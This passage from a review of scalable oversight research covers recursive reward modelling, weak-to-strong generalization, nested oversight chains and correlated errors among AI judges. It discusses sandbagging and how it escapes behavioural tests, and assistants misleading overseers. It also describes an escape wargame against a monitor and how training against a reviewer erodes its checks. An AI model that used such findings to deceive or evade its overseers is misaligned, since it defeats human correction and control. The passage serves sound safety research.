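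These models are small and old by current standards, and Wen and colleagues hadn't trained them to criticize. Models trained to do so would probably do better, as CriticGPT did. Developers already use critiques of critiques for mathematical proofs, where errors are more clear-cut than in most work.

### People who already know the model's answer

In all these experiments, the person's final judgement has to be better than accepting the model's answer. Recchia and colleagues tested this with questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, subjects in which few participants had any expertise. They told participants that the AI model was right most of the time but not always, and it was right on three questions out of four.

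In their first study, 192 people gave an initial answer and then questioned GPT-3.5 about it. Their accuracy rose from about 56% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer. Before the conversation, half of them had read the model's arguments for both possible answers, much like a one-round debate. These participants did better on the questions the model got wrong, but not significantly better overall.

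The second study gave people more time and better sources. In it, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, researching each one online for about 20 minutes after seeing GPT-4's answer. Half of them also received a list of AI-written questions to research, which is closer to the help A2 would provide. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help a non-expert, so better assistance might have improved the result.

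After their research, people in both groups were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and verifying each one can make the conclusion seem more likely to be right. Ten people who did the research without any AI help scored 73% on average, about the same as everyone else. The top two scored higher than all 106 participants in the main study, but ten people are too few to show that working alone is better.

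In an earlier, more encouraging experiment, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, people who talked with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to answer factual questions correctly. People may have succeeded by relying on their own knowledge when they had it and deferring to the model when they didn't. That strategy will help less as models come to know nearly everything their judges know.

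These studies don't refute recursive reward modelling, because nobody had trained the assistants on human judgements of how helpful they were. They suggest that a person should, if possible, see the objections before learning which answer the model prefers. But when A1's output is a finished novel or program, the person can't avoid knowing what A1 proposed. They may also expect it to be good, since nobody would use an agent they thought incompetent.

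### Assistants that mislead

A2 can mislead the person by raising a false objection or by leaving out a real one. The scheme's main protection is that people judge A2 before relying on it. In the 2022 essay, Leike recommends that they evaluate each kind of assistance separately before using it to evaluate harder work. For example, if A2 claims that a program fails on a particular date, the person can check by running the program with that date.

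This protection weakens once a reward model replaces the person. A2 then trains on predicted judgements, so it can learn to make objections that score well whether or not they are true. Leike and colleagues illustrate the danger with an experiment in which Atari agents trained against a fixed reward model. The agents' predicted score kept rising while their real score collapsed. Leike and colleagues recommend collecting human feedback throughout training so that people can correct such errors as they appear. People would therefore have to keep judging A2's objections as A2 became better at making them convincing.

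When an assistant omits a flaw, the person has nothing to check. Planted flaws can help catch these omissions. A developer can insert a known bug, as McAleese and colleagues did, and see whether A2 reports it. But the results may not carry over to real errors, since they acknowledge that their inserted bugs were quite different from the ones models make naturally. A dishonest assistant that could recognize a planted bug might also report it and keep quiet about others.

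As in iterated amplification, the model in training may know something that its overseer can't verify. Leike considers an agent that writes code relying on a number being prime but gives no evidence that it is. A2 can point out the missing evidence, and the person should reject the code. This rule applies whether the agent is honestly following a good intuition or hiding a bug. It therefore also rejects some correct work, and the person then has to use a slower program or do the job without the agent.

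Leike accepts that the loss could be substantial. If a model could predict the effects of a new drug without being able to explain its predictions, even a person with good AI assistance couldn't tell whether the drug was safe without running trials, and trials might miss side effects that take years to appear. He expects recursive reward modelling to stop working at some level of difficulty, but argues that it only needs to work for long enough to supervise AI systems that do research on better methods.

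### Do errors build up?

Leike and colleagues call it an important open question whether small mistakes by one agent lead to larger mistakes in the next. If they don't, and reward modelling works at each step, the case for the scheme resembles a proof by induction. People can judge the first assistant directly, and each trustworthy assistant makes it possible to train another trustworthy agent. But the induction needs every step to preserve trustworthiness completely, because small losses can add up over several steps.

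A simple model shows what is at stake. Suppose each round of training introduces new errors at a rate b and multiplies the previous agent's error rate by a factor a:

eₖ₊₁ = a·eₖ + b.

Suppose the first agent's error rate and b are both 2%. If a is 0.5, so that each round corrects half of the errors it inherits, the error rate never exceeds 4%. If a is 1.5, the error rate passes 26% by the fifth agent. Adding levels is therefore fairly safe when a is below 1 but dangerous when it is above 1.

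Leike and colleagues suggest ways to reduce a, such as using several assistants at once or training agents to look for each other's mistakes. Several assistants will help less if they make the same mistakes, which is a risk because the scheme allows all the agents to share weights. Existing experiments provide little evidence about the size of a. OpenAI used a single level of critics, which people judged without help from another trained assistant, and Wen and colleagues didn't train their critics between levels.

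## Can a chain of weaker judges supervise a stronger system?

Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling are meant to keep the overseer more capable than the system it judges. The alternative is to accept a weaker overseer and keep the gap in capability small at each step of a chain. Whether this can work depends partly on how much a judge can find out about a system more capable than itself.

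### What testing can reveal

In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) approaches this question by asking what a judge can tell apart. For example, a judge might mark worked solutions but read only the final answer. If the reasoning is either valid or flawed and the answer is a digit from 0 to 9, there are 20 possible solutions. The judge sorts them by answer into ten pairs, and can't tell the solution with valid reasoning from the one with flawed reasoning in each pair. Such a sorting is called a partition. One partition is finer than another if it separates everything the other separates, and more.

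In what Mahran calls the echo test, the judge sends an examinee a solution and asks for one that looks the same. An examinee that reads both the reasoning and the answer can always reply with valid reasoning and the same answer, so it passes all 20 times. An examinee that reads only the answer can send exactly the same replies, so the judge can't tell which of the two can read reasoning. But an examinee that mistakes an 8 for a 3 has to reply to both digits in the same way, so it fails on at least one of them.

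Mahran proves that this asymmetry is general. If an examinee draws every distinction its judge draws, it perceives enough to pass any test the judge can grade, as long as each question has an acceptable reply. If it misses one of the judge's distinctions, it fails the echo test once the judge has tried both of the inputs it confuses. Even an examinee that picks its replies at random gets such a pair right at most a quarter of the time, and its chance of getting the pair right five times in a row is below one in a thousand.

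A judge that is more capable than the system below it can therefore expose that system's blind spots by testing thoroughly. A pass from a less capable judge shows only that the system is at least as perceptive as the judge, which was already assumed. It doesn't show whether the judge was perceptive enough for the job, because an inadequate judge gives the same pass as an adequate one. Harder questions and better prompts don't help, because they change what the system reveals but don't improve the judge's perception.

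If a model copies a weaker model exactly, no judge that looks only at behaviour can tell them apart, however capable the judge is. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. Treating failures on the echo test as suspicious is a poor way to detect it, because under thorough testing this flags every examinee that is honestly weaker than the judge and misses every one that perfectly imitates the judge's equal. Mahran concludes that a developer who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks some dangerous ability must assume that the model is cooperating.

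These results rest on strong assumptions. The examinee's reply must depend only on the current input, not on earlier questions. The judge must try every relevant input, which is impossible in practice, and Mahran doesn't estimate how many tests would be enough. The groups must also have sharp boundaries, whereas a real model may only partly detect a difference.

Another problem is that the theory counts copying as perception. A language model that can repeat its prompt word for word can tell any two prompts apart, so by this definition it never makes coarser distinctions than its judge. The half of the theory that helps overseers therefore has little direct use. A model's wrong answers show a lack of skill, which the theory doesn't measure.

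The half that worries overseers is also weaker in practice than in theory. Mahran shows that a perfect disguise exists, but to use it a model would have to know how its judge perceives things, be able to work out the right replies, and have a reason to do so. Current attempts are imperfect. In experiments by Chloe Li, Mary Phuong and Noah Siegel, which Mahran cites, models sandbagged while another model monitored their reasoning. The monitor approved 2–6% of the successful attempts when the models didn't know about it and 16–36% when they did, so it still caught most of them.

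Developers can also alter the model, which the theorem about exact copies doesn't cover. Tice and colleagues, whom Mahran also cites, added random noise to the weights of models told to underperform, which raised their scores in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. The noise probably disrupted the underperformance before it damaged the underlying skill.

### Learning more than the teacher knows

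Mahran's limits concern what a judge can certify, but a judge's feedback might still teach a system more than the judge could check. In weak-to-strong generalization, a stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels outperforms the weaker model. The hope is that the strong model already has the relevant knowledge from earlier training and needs the labels only to learn which task to apply it to. The essay *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* gives the example of training a model to tell the truth on questions people can answer, so that it will also tell the truth on questions they can't.

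Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set up the standard experiment at OpenAI. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a large model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, which gives a ceiling. The share of the performance gap recovered is

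(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap. A share of 0 means the student matched its teacher, and a negative share means it did worse.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest was trained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. On 22 language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a teacher at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap. On chess puzzles, the student recovered close to none of it with the weakest teachers and more than 40% when the teacher was close to it in size. Results were worst in reward modelling, where the student usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%. This weakness matters for oversight because reward modelling involves predicting human judgements, which is the task most like an overseer's.

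A student can also learn its teacher's mistakes. With unlimited data and a perfect fit to the labels, it would reproduce all of them and recover none of the performance gap. In the reward modelling experiments, students much larger than their teachers often improved at first and then got worse within a single pass through the data. Stopping at the best point would have recovered about five more percentage points of the gap, but finding that point requires the correct answers. However, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones.

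Burns and colleagues got much better results on the language tasks by also rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when these contradicted the labels. For the weakest teacher and the strongest student, the median share rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. This is hard to reconcile with the rule of strict levels, because the student now helps decide which of its overseer's judgements to ignore. The method works when the student's confident answers are better than the teacher's, but the teacher cannot check whether they are.

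The researchers could check because they had the correct answers, which a person supervising a model beyond human ability wouldn't have. Burns and colleagues point out two other differences that may make their results look too good. A future model will probably know a great deal about how people think, so human errors may be easier for it to imitate than a small model's errors. The strong models' training data also included plenty of human-level work, which may have made human-level skill easier to draw out than superhuman skill, for which there would be no such examples.

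### Teaching in small steps

Intermediate models could help when a teacher is much weaker than its student. Burns and colleagues trained a slightly larger model on the weakest model's labels, then had it label new examples for a larger one, using two intermediate sizes before the final student. In chess, this recovered more of the performance gap than training the final student directly on the weakest model's labels, especially for the largest students. In preliminary tests, it helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

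In chess, the share recovered shrank as the gap grew, so several small steps avoided the worst losses. On the other tasks, the share stayed about the same or rose with the gap, so small steps offered little benefit. OpenAI's summary of the work, *weak to strong generalization*, listed the chain among approaches that showed "signs of life".

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) got a much stronger result in *Trust Functions* by filtering the weak teacher's labels. Their trust function is a small neural network that takes the teacher's internal activity as the teacher finishes an answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. They train it on examples with known answers, apply it to new ones, and keep only the labels it scores highest. This can work because a model's internal activity often contains evidence about whether its answer is right that the answer itself doesn't show.

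The smallest teacher, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, found the right move in only 6.9% of test chess puzzles, but about 95% of the labels that passed the filter were correct. Uzunoğlu and colleagues then built a chain from this model up to one with 14 billion parameters, in which each student became the next teacher. The table gives the percentage of puzzles the largest model solved.

| Labels used | One step from the 0.6B model | Chain of models |
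|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.1 | 39.1 |
| Filtered | 44.1 | 48.2 |

Chaining alone added one percentage point, filtering alone added six, and the two together added ten. A chain seems to need some way of removing errors between steps, since otherwise each student learns most of its teacher's mistakes. A single filtered step from an 8-billion-parameter model gave 46.1%, two points less than the chain, so the extra steps did more than supply a better final teacher.

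The filtered chain also beat the same 14-billion-parameter model trained on an equal number of correct answers, which solved 40.0%. Most of the gain came from the filter's choice of puzzles rather than from the weak teachers knowing more than the answer key. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the puzzles chosen by the filter in the one-step experiment but replaced the teacher's moves with the official solutions, the student scored 43.6%, almost as much as with the teacher's moves. The filter tended to choose easier puzzles, but that alone can't explain the gain, because a random selection with the same mix of difficulty did worse than the unfiltered labels at this size. A small part of the gain came from moves that the answer key marked wrong, although a chess engine often rated them higher.

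This is good evidence that errors don't have to grow along a chain, but it covers only one family of models on one task. The filter also relies on correct answers from outside the chain at every step, because each new teacher needs its own trust function, and training one takes puzzles with known solutions. Uzunoğlu and colleagues reply that the known answers can come from an easier or better-studied set of problems. They showed this for general knowledge and mathematics, where a trust function trained on one benchmark worked on another in the same format. It worked less well when the format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess.

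Even in chess, the filter didn't always close the gap. A 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 student reached 41.5% in one filtered step, compared with 54.5% when it learned from correct answers.

### When weak labels do harm

Each step up a chain is meant to reach work that the previous overseer couldn't do, so the new teacher will often be labelling unfamiliar material. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) tested this with image recognition in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. They trained weak models on ordinary photographs and had them label photographs distorted in 19 ways. For 11 of the 19 distortions, strong models trained on those labels were less accurate than their weak teachers.

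To remedy this, Jeon and colleagues use several weak teachers. The student first learns from images on which all the teachers agree, then learns how much weight to give each one. It usually gave the most weight to the most accurate teacher, although it was given no correct labels. On unfamiliar data, the method beat the best alternatives by more than 30%. The method depends on the teachers making different mistakes.

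Another option is to ignore the teacher's label when the student is likely to be right on its own. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) train the strong model to predict whether it can answer a question correctly. If it predicts that it can, they train it on its own answer. Otherwise, they train it on the weak label, adjusted to agree with the labels of similar questions. With GPT-2 as the teacher and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student, the share of the gap recovered rose from 46% to 65% on science questions and from 4% to 15% on one reading test. On that reading test, the share for Burns and colleagues' confidence method was −11%, meaning the student did worse than its teacher.

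Like the confidence method, this method works by moving some of the judging from the overseer to the system it oversees. That is reasonable for science questions, where the student has no stake in the answer, but riskier when the question is whether the student's own behaviour is acceptable. Lang and colleagues also use correct answers from other datasets to train the predictor of what the student knows, so this method too depends on someone outside the chain.

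*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect some loss when a weaker system supervises a stronger one. It models the strong system as a mixture of hidden concepts whose weights change when the system is trained for a new task. In this model, training on weak labels leaves an error that no amount of extra data removes, even if the strong system rewrites the labels first. The paper also describes an idealized procedure that would remove the error, though it may be impractical for real tasks such as mathematical reasoning. Researchers have proved under other assumptions that weak labels can be enough, so a permanent loss is possible but not established for every chain.

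### The arithmetic of a nested chain

In all these experiments the student was trying to learn, but a dangerous system might try to get past its overseer. Engels and colleagues built their account of nested scalable oversight around that case. They treat each step of the chain as a game between an overseer and a stronger model, which becomes the next overseer only if its own overseer wins.

They score the players with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If the overseer has rating O and its adversary has rating A,

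P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((A − O)/400)).

Equal ratings give an even chance. An overseer 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

A model has one rating as an overseer and another as an adversary, and both may depend on its general capability. Engels and colleagues expect each rating to stay flat while the model is too weak to play the game at all, then rise in a straight line, then level off once the model plays so well that further capability makes no difference. They found this shape in a simple counting game. The theory of chains uses the rising part, where the slope is the number of rating points gained per point of general capability, written mₒ for an overseer and mₐ for an adversary.

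Let G be the gap in general capability between the first overseer and the final adversary, and let D be the gap between their ratings in the game. Divide G into n equal steps and set the first overseer's rating at zero. At step k, the ratings are

Oₖ = (k − 1)·mₒ·G/n

Aₖ = D − mₐ·G + k·mₐ·G/n.

The last adversary, at k = n, has rating D, as it should. If pₖ is the overseer's chance of winning at step k, the chain succeeds only if every overseer wins, so

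P(n) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

When both slopes are 1, subtracting one rating from the other gives a deficit of D − G + G/n at every step, and the formula becomes

P(n) = (1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400))⁻ⁿ.

Adding steps reduces the deficit, which raises the chance of winning each game, but the overseers then have to win more games. Two worked cases show this tradeoff. A negative deficit means the overseer has the higher rating.

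| G | D | Steps | Deficit at each step | Chance of winning each step | Chance of winning them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 1 | 300 | 15% | 15% |
| 500 | 300 | 2 | 50 | 43% | 18% |
| 500 | 300 | 3 | −33 | 55% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 6 | −833 | 99% | 95% |

With a gap of 500, a second step raises the chance of success slightly and a third lowers it. With a gap of 1,000, six steps almost double the chance of success. The larger gap is easier to bridge because the overseer in that case has a much bigger advantage when the players are equally capable. Small steps bring the players closer to equal capability, which is useful only if the overseer has a large advantage there. The quantity D − G is the adversary's advantage over an overseer of equal general capability. In the first case it is −200, so even with tiny steps the overseer would win each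 game only 76% of the time. In the second it is −1,000, so an equally capable overseer would win more than 99% of the time.

If the adversary has the advantage between equals, a chain seems worse than a single attempt. Engels and colleagues prove this for D = G and for very large D, and their numerical results agree for values of D in between. When the game heavily favours overseers, the best number of steps is about G/174, which gives six for a gap of G = 1,000.

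A 95% chance of success would still be low for a system that could do serious damage. Engels and colleagues compare oversight with American aviation, where the standard is less than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours. They also point out that developers might have to repeat the process. With an independent 95% chance of success each time, the chance of avoiding any failure would fall to about half after 14 repetitions.

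### Four games

Engels and colleagues estimated real slopes by having language models play four games against each other. In Mafia, a party game, a group tries to identify the player secretly working against it. In debate, the judge is the overseer and both debaters are adversaries. In code auditing, one model hides a fault in a program and another inspects the program. In the wargame, a role-play, an AI system tries to escape from a company while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates and decides who won.

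In debate and the wargame, more capable models were better overseers but hardly better adversaries. In Mafia, capability helped both sides, but it helped overseers more. Worryingly, in code auditing it helped adversaries more than overseers. More capable adversaries were better at making working faults, though auditors found those faults just as often as the working faults of less capable adversaries.

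The table shows the calculated chance of success with the best number of steps when the final adversary's general capability is 400 points higher than the first overseer's.

| Game | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Code auditing | 10.0% |
| Wargame | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is little better than chance, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half of the time in a single debate. Random play almost never wins the other games, so debate's much higher score overstates its advantage. In those games, the chance of success falls towards zero by the time the gap reaches about 1,000 points.

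These figures are rough. Engels and colleagues measured general capability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot responses, so the ratings partly reflect style. In early 2025, they tested 14 models, most of which played all four games. The ratings ranged from 1,103 for Llama 3.2 3B to 1,377 for a version of GPT-4o, a difference of 274 points. The estimates for a 400-point gap therefore assume that the fitted lines continue beyond that range. Current models are far more capable than any of these, and nobody knows whether the slopes are the same for them. The adversaries were also following instructions to deceive, and that kind of deception may be easier to detect than deception a model has learned in training.

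Engels and colleagues didn't run a complete chain in any of the games. They measured single steps and multiplied the results, which assumes that once an overseer beats a stronger model, that model is fit to oversee the next one. But losing a game of Mafia doesn't make a model trustworthy. In a real chain, the overseer would have to use what it learned to train or select a better-behaved model, and that could fail even if the overseer had caught every deception in the game.

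Multiplying also assumes that the steps are independent, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may not be. The chain's actual chance of success could therefore be higher or lower than the product. In the two-step example above, each overseer has a 43% chance of winning. If whatever lets the first win also guarantees that the second wins, the chain succeeds 43% of the time instead of 18%. But a model might also pass the first step with a subtle fault that the first overseer, the weaker of the two, may miss, and that fault could make the model a worse judge at the second step than its rating suggests.

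## When do separate levels end up acting as one?

Suppose three judges each err on 10% of cases and decide by majority vote. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two judges err or when all three do, which happens with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8%. If they always err together, the majority errs 10% of the time, and the second and third judges add nothing.

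Real judges are usually somewhere in between. Suppose all three fail together on 5% of cases because of a shared blind spot, and the rest of their errors are independent. The majority then errs about 5.8% of the time. Adding judges can bring that closer to 5%, but never below it. Shared blind spots also limit checks made one after another, as in a ladder. If a reviewer and a person each miss 10% of bugs, 1% get past both if their misses are independent, and 10% if they miss the same bugs.

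Iterated amplification needs independent errors too. Small error rates add up when an answer depends on many subanswers, so Paul Christiano proposed reliability amplification in 2016 to offset them. Three copies of an agent discuss a decision, each proposes an action, and they vote on the proposals. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of being bad, the chance that two or more are bad is about 0.03%. A single bad copy should lose the vote, as long as the good copies can recognize a good proposal and the bad one isn't much cleverer than they are.

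The post *universality and security amplification* gives the example of a person who has a destructive urge on one day in a million. A group of copies of that person might act destructively on only one day in a billion, because a large group is very unlikely to have more than one bad member at once. But that holds only if the copies fail independently. If a particular question gives every copy a 60% chance of error, a majority vote of three is wrong 65% of the time, which is worse than relying on one copy.

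### Mistakes in common

Two good judges will agree often even if they have nothing in common. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. A measure of similarity has to subtract this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If the two judges actually match on 91% of questions, κ is 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refines this measure by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and using the probability a model gives to each option.

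Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge written answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, even though Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and Qwen2.5 7B scored 41%. Across all the models, judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is harmless, since accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After they controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

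This probably happens because a judge with no answer key tends to accept the answer it would have given itself, so it passes mistakes it would also make and rejects correct answers to questions it gets wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found both effects, with judges overrating models less accurate than themselves and underrating more accurate ones. Unlike self-preference in a single model, this doesn't require the judge to favor or recognize any feature of the answer.

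Similarity also limits what a weak judge can teach. Goel and colleagues repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks, and students gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed more from their teacher's. They also looked at questions that the teacher got right but a student trained on correct answers got wrong. Students trained on the teacher's labels instead answered 42% of these correctly, so some of what they learned was knowledge only the teacher had.

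### Do different developers make different errors?

Kim and colleagues tested over 350 models and found that buying the judge from another company does less to prevent shared mistakes than one might expect. On a leaderboard with three wrong options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a larger leaderboard the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Sharing a developer added about seven percentage points to this rate on the larger leaderboard and two on the smaller one. When both models were wrong, more accurate pairs agreed more often, even if they came from different companies.

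In the oddest case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between them. If these two models had served as separate levels of a hierarchy, they would have acted almost as one on these questions.

Even independent models will agree on wrong answers more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong options tempt everyone. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, use the answers of other models to estimate how hard each question is and how tempting each wrong option is, and count only the agreement these estimates don't explain. They give extra weight to joint failures on easy questions, where two independent models would seldom both fail. Among 18 models from six families,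 they still found significant excess agreement. Judges with more excess agreement with the model they were judging tended to endorse more wrong answers, with a correlation of about 0.5.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts correlation into a number of votes. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Kohli's nine judges came from seven families and included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. Their average correlation was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.2. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6.

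The panel of nine judges was right on 72% of 1,000 items. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. Each of the three most correlated pairs consisted of models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most correlated pair.

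The correct answer in this test was the one most of 100 human annotators chose, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the panel was worth only 2.7 votes even on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, and about two votes on a separate test with fixed correct answers. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people is worth four to six votes. This comparison favors people, because a mistake made by most annotators would count as the right answer.

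Results on newer models are similar. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model was wrong on 5.2% of a set of maths problems. No vote among them could have been right on those problems, so a panel's accuracy can't exceed 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that all its members get wrong. The correlations between pairs of models predicted a β of only 2.3%. The 5.2% comes from 17 problems, and a few of those may have faulty answer keys, which would make the models look more alike than they are.

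Chen also proves that pairwise correlations can't determine β. For example, suppose three judges answer four questions and each gets two wrong. In one arrangement, a different pair of judges errs on each of three questions and nobody errs on the fourth. In another, all three err on one question, and a different judge errs alone on each of the others. In both, any two judges err together on exactly one question, so the pairwise correlations are the same. But β rises from 0 in the first arrangement to 25% in the second, while the number of questions the majority gets wrong falls from three to one. Comparing judges two at a time therefore isn't enough to predict how a panel will perform.

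Correlations between models vary widely on other kinds of work. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.90 among most of the models it tested on 62 tasks, but only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, the two most correlated judges in Kohli's panel. Two models that are nearly independent on one task may therefore act almost as a single judge on another.

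Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialized decision models, which are faster and cheaper, and found that the two kinds made correlated errors. The paper lists several possible causes, including overly literal reading and conventions that the human raters followed but never wrote down, but its data can't show which are responsible. If unwritten conventions are the cause, better instructions might help more than a new judge.

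### Judges that favour their own students

Levels can also become alike when one is trained on the other's output. Developers often use a strong model to write training examples for a weaker one, and distillation in iterated amplification does this by design. If the strong model then judges the weaker one, it gives inflated scores to answers in a style it taught. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *Preference Leakage* and call it by that name.

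GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and a separate copy of the small model Mistral 7B was trained on each set of answers. The three large models then compared the resulting students two at a time. If GPT-4o's student wins 60% of its comparisons when GPT-4o judges them and 40% when Gemini does, GPT-4o's figure is 20% above the average of the two. The leakage score is the mean of this percentage and the equivalent one for Gemini and its student.

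The score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, but about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. Because the score compares one judge with another, any preference they share cancels out, so a score near zero doesn't prove that GPT-4o and Llama were fair.

Leakage fell as the judge became less closely related to the model that wrote the training data:

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
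|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The data writer had itself trained on the judge's output | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The judges couldn't reliably tell which answers came from their own students, so hiding the author's name wouldn't solve the problem. A small text classifier identified the student 82% of the time, which suggests the students had picked up recognizable habits. When Li, Sun and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style, leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

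Training a student on a judge's choices between pairs of answers, which is closer to what an overseer does, produced a score of only 5.2%. This is encouraging for hierarchies whose upper levels grade work without supplying examples. But all three judges in the main experiment date from 2024, and the effect may be larger or smaller with current ones.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Style is visible in the text, but Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. They called this subliminal learning. For example, they instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number, then trained a student model on the lists. The student, which started from the same base model as the teacher, often came to prefer owls too.

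*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in one direction, which slightly changes the numbers the teacher writes. A student with similar internals can reproduce those numbers most easily by shifting in the same direction, and that shift also produces the love of owls. In a model with different internals, shifting in that direction reproduces the numbers less well.

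Cloud and colleagues believed that the teacher and student had to share a base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using versions of Pythia, a small model with 160 million parameters. They counted how often a student preferred the animal more strongly than every control student did, and measured how large the increase was in those cases.

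| Teacher and student | Runs beating every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared base model isn't necessary, but transfer is far stronger with one. Transfer also occurred when the student wrote ordinary text and the teacher supplied only its probabilities for each next word. This is a form of grading, and transfer took less training this way than when the student copied numbers. An overseer that grades its trainee word by word could therefore pass on more than its verdicts.

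Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a training method that saves computing resources by leaving a model's weights fixed and training a small addition to them. In the paper's experiments, transfer disappeared when training could change all the weights. Transfer also depended heavily on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training.

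*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) disputes the first claim. A student trained with the smallest LoRA addition named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained. But other ways of restricting how much training changes a model also strengthened transfer, so the effect isn't specific to LoRA. More data strengthened it too, and with enough data even unrestricted training passed on the preference. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer when they trained all of Pythia's weights. The word "artifact" therefore seems wrong, but the finding about prompts still stands and is somewhat reassuring for ladders whose levels work under different instructions.

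These experiments mostly concern simple preferences, such as a favourite animal, and don't show that a reviewer's leniency towards a certain kind of bug would spread in the same way. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's trait can strengthen a different trait in the student, so a developer who tests only for the original trait can miss the transfer.

### Training against the judge

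Levels that start out different can converge when the lower one trains on the higher one's verdicts. Suppose a reviewer wrongly passes 1% of bad programs, and the code writer can't solve a particular problem. If the writer makes 100 independent attempts, there is a 63% chance that at least one bad program passes. Training then makes programs like that one more common. Eventually the reviewer may be unable to fault most of what the writer produces, and its approval will then be very weak evidence of quality.

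A second reviewer helps only if it catches what the first one misses. Suppose each reviewer passes 2% of ordinary bad programs. If their errors are independent, the second also passes 2% of the programs that fooled the first. If they share half their errors, it passes 50% of them. Before training, the shared errors affect only 1% of bad programs and are easy to overlook. After a model is trained against the first reviewer, nearly every bad program it writes fools that reviewer, so half get past both. A correlation measured on ordinary work can therefore make a hierarchy look much safer than it will be after training.

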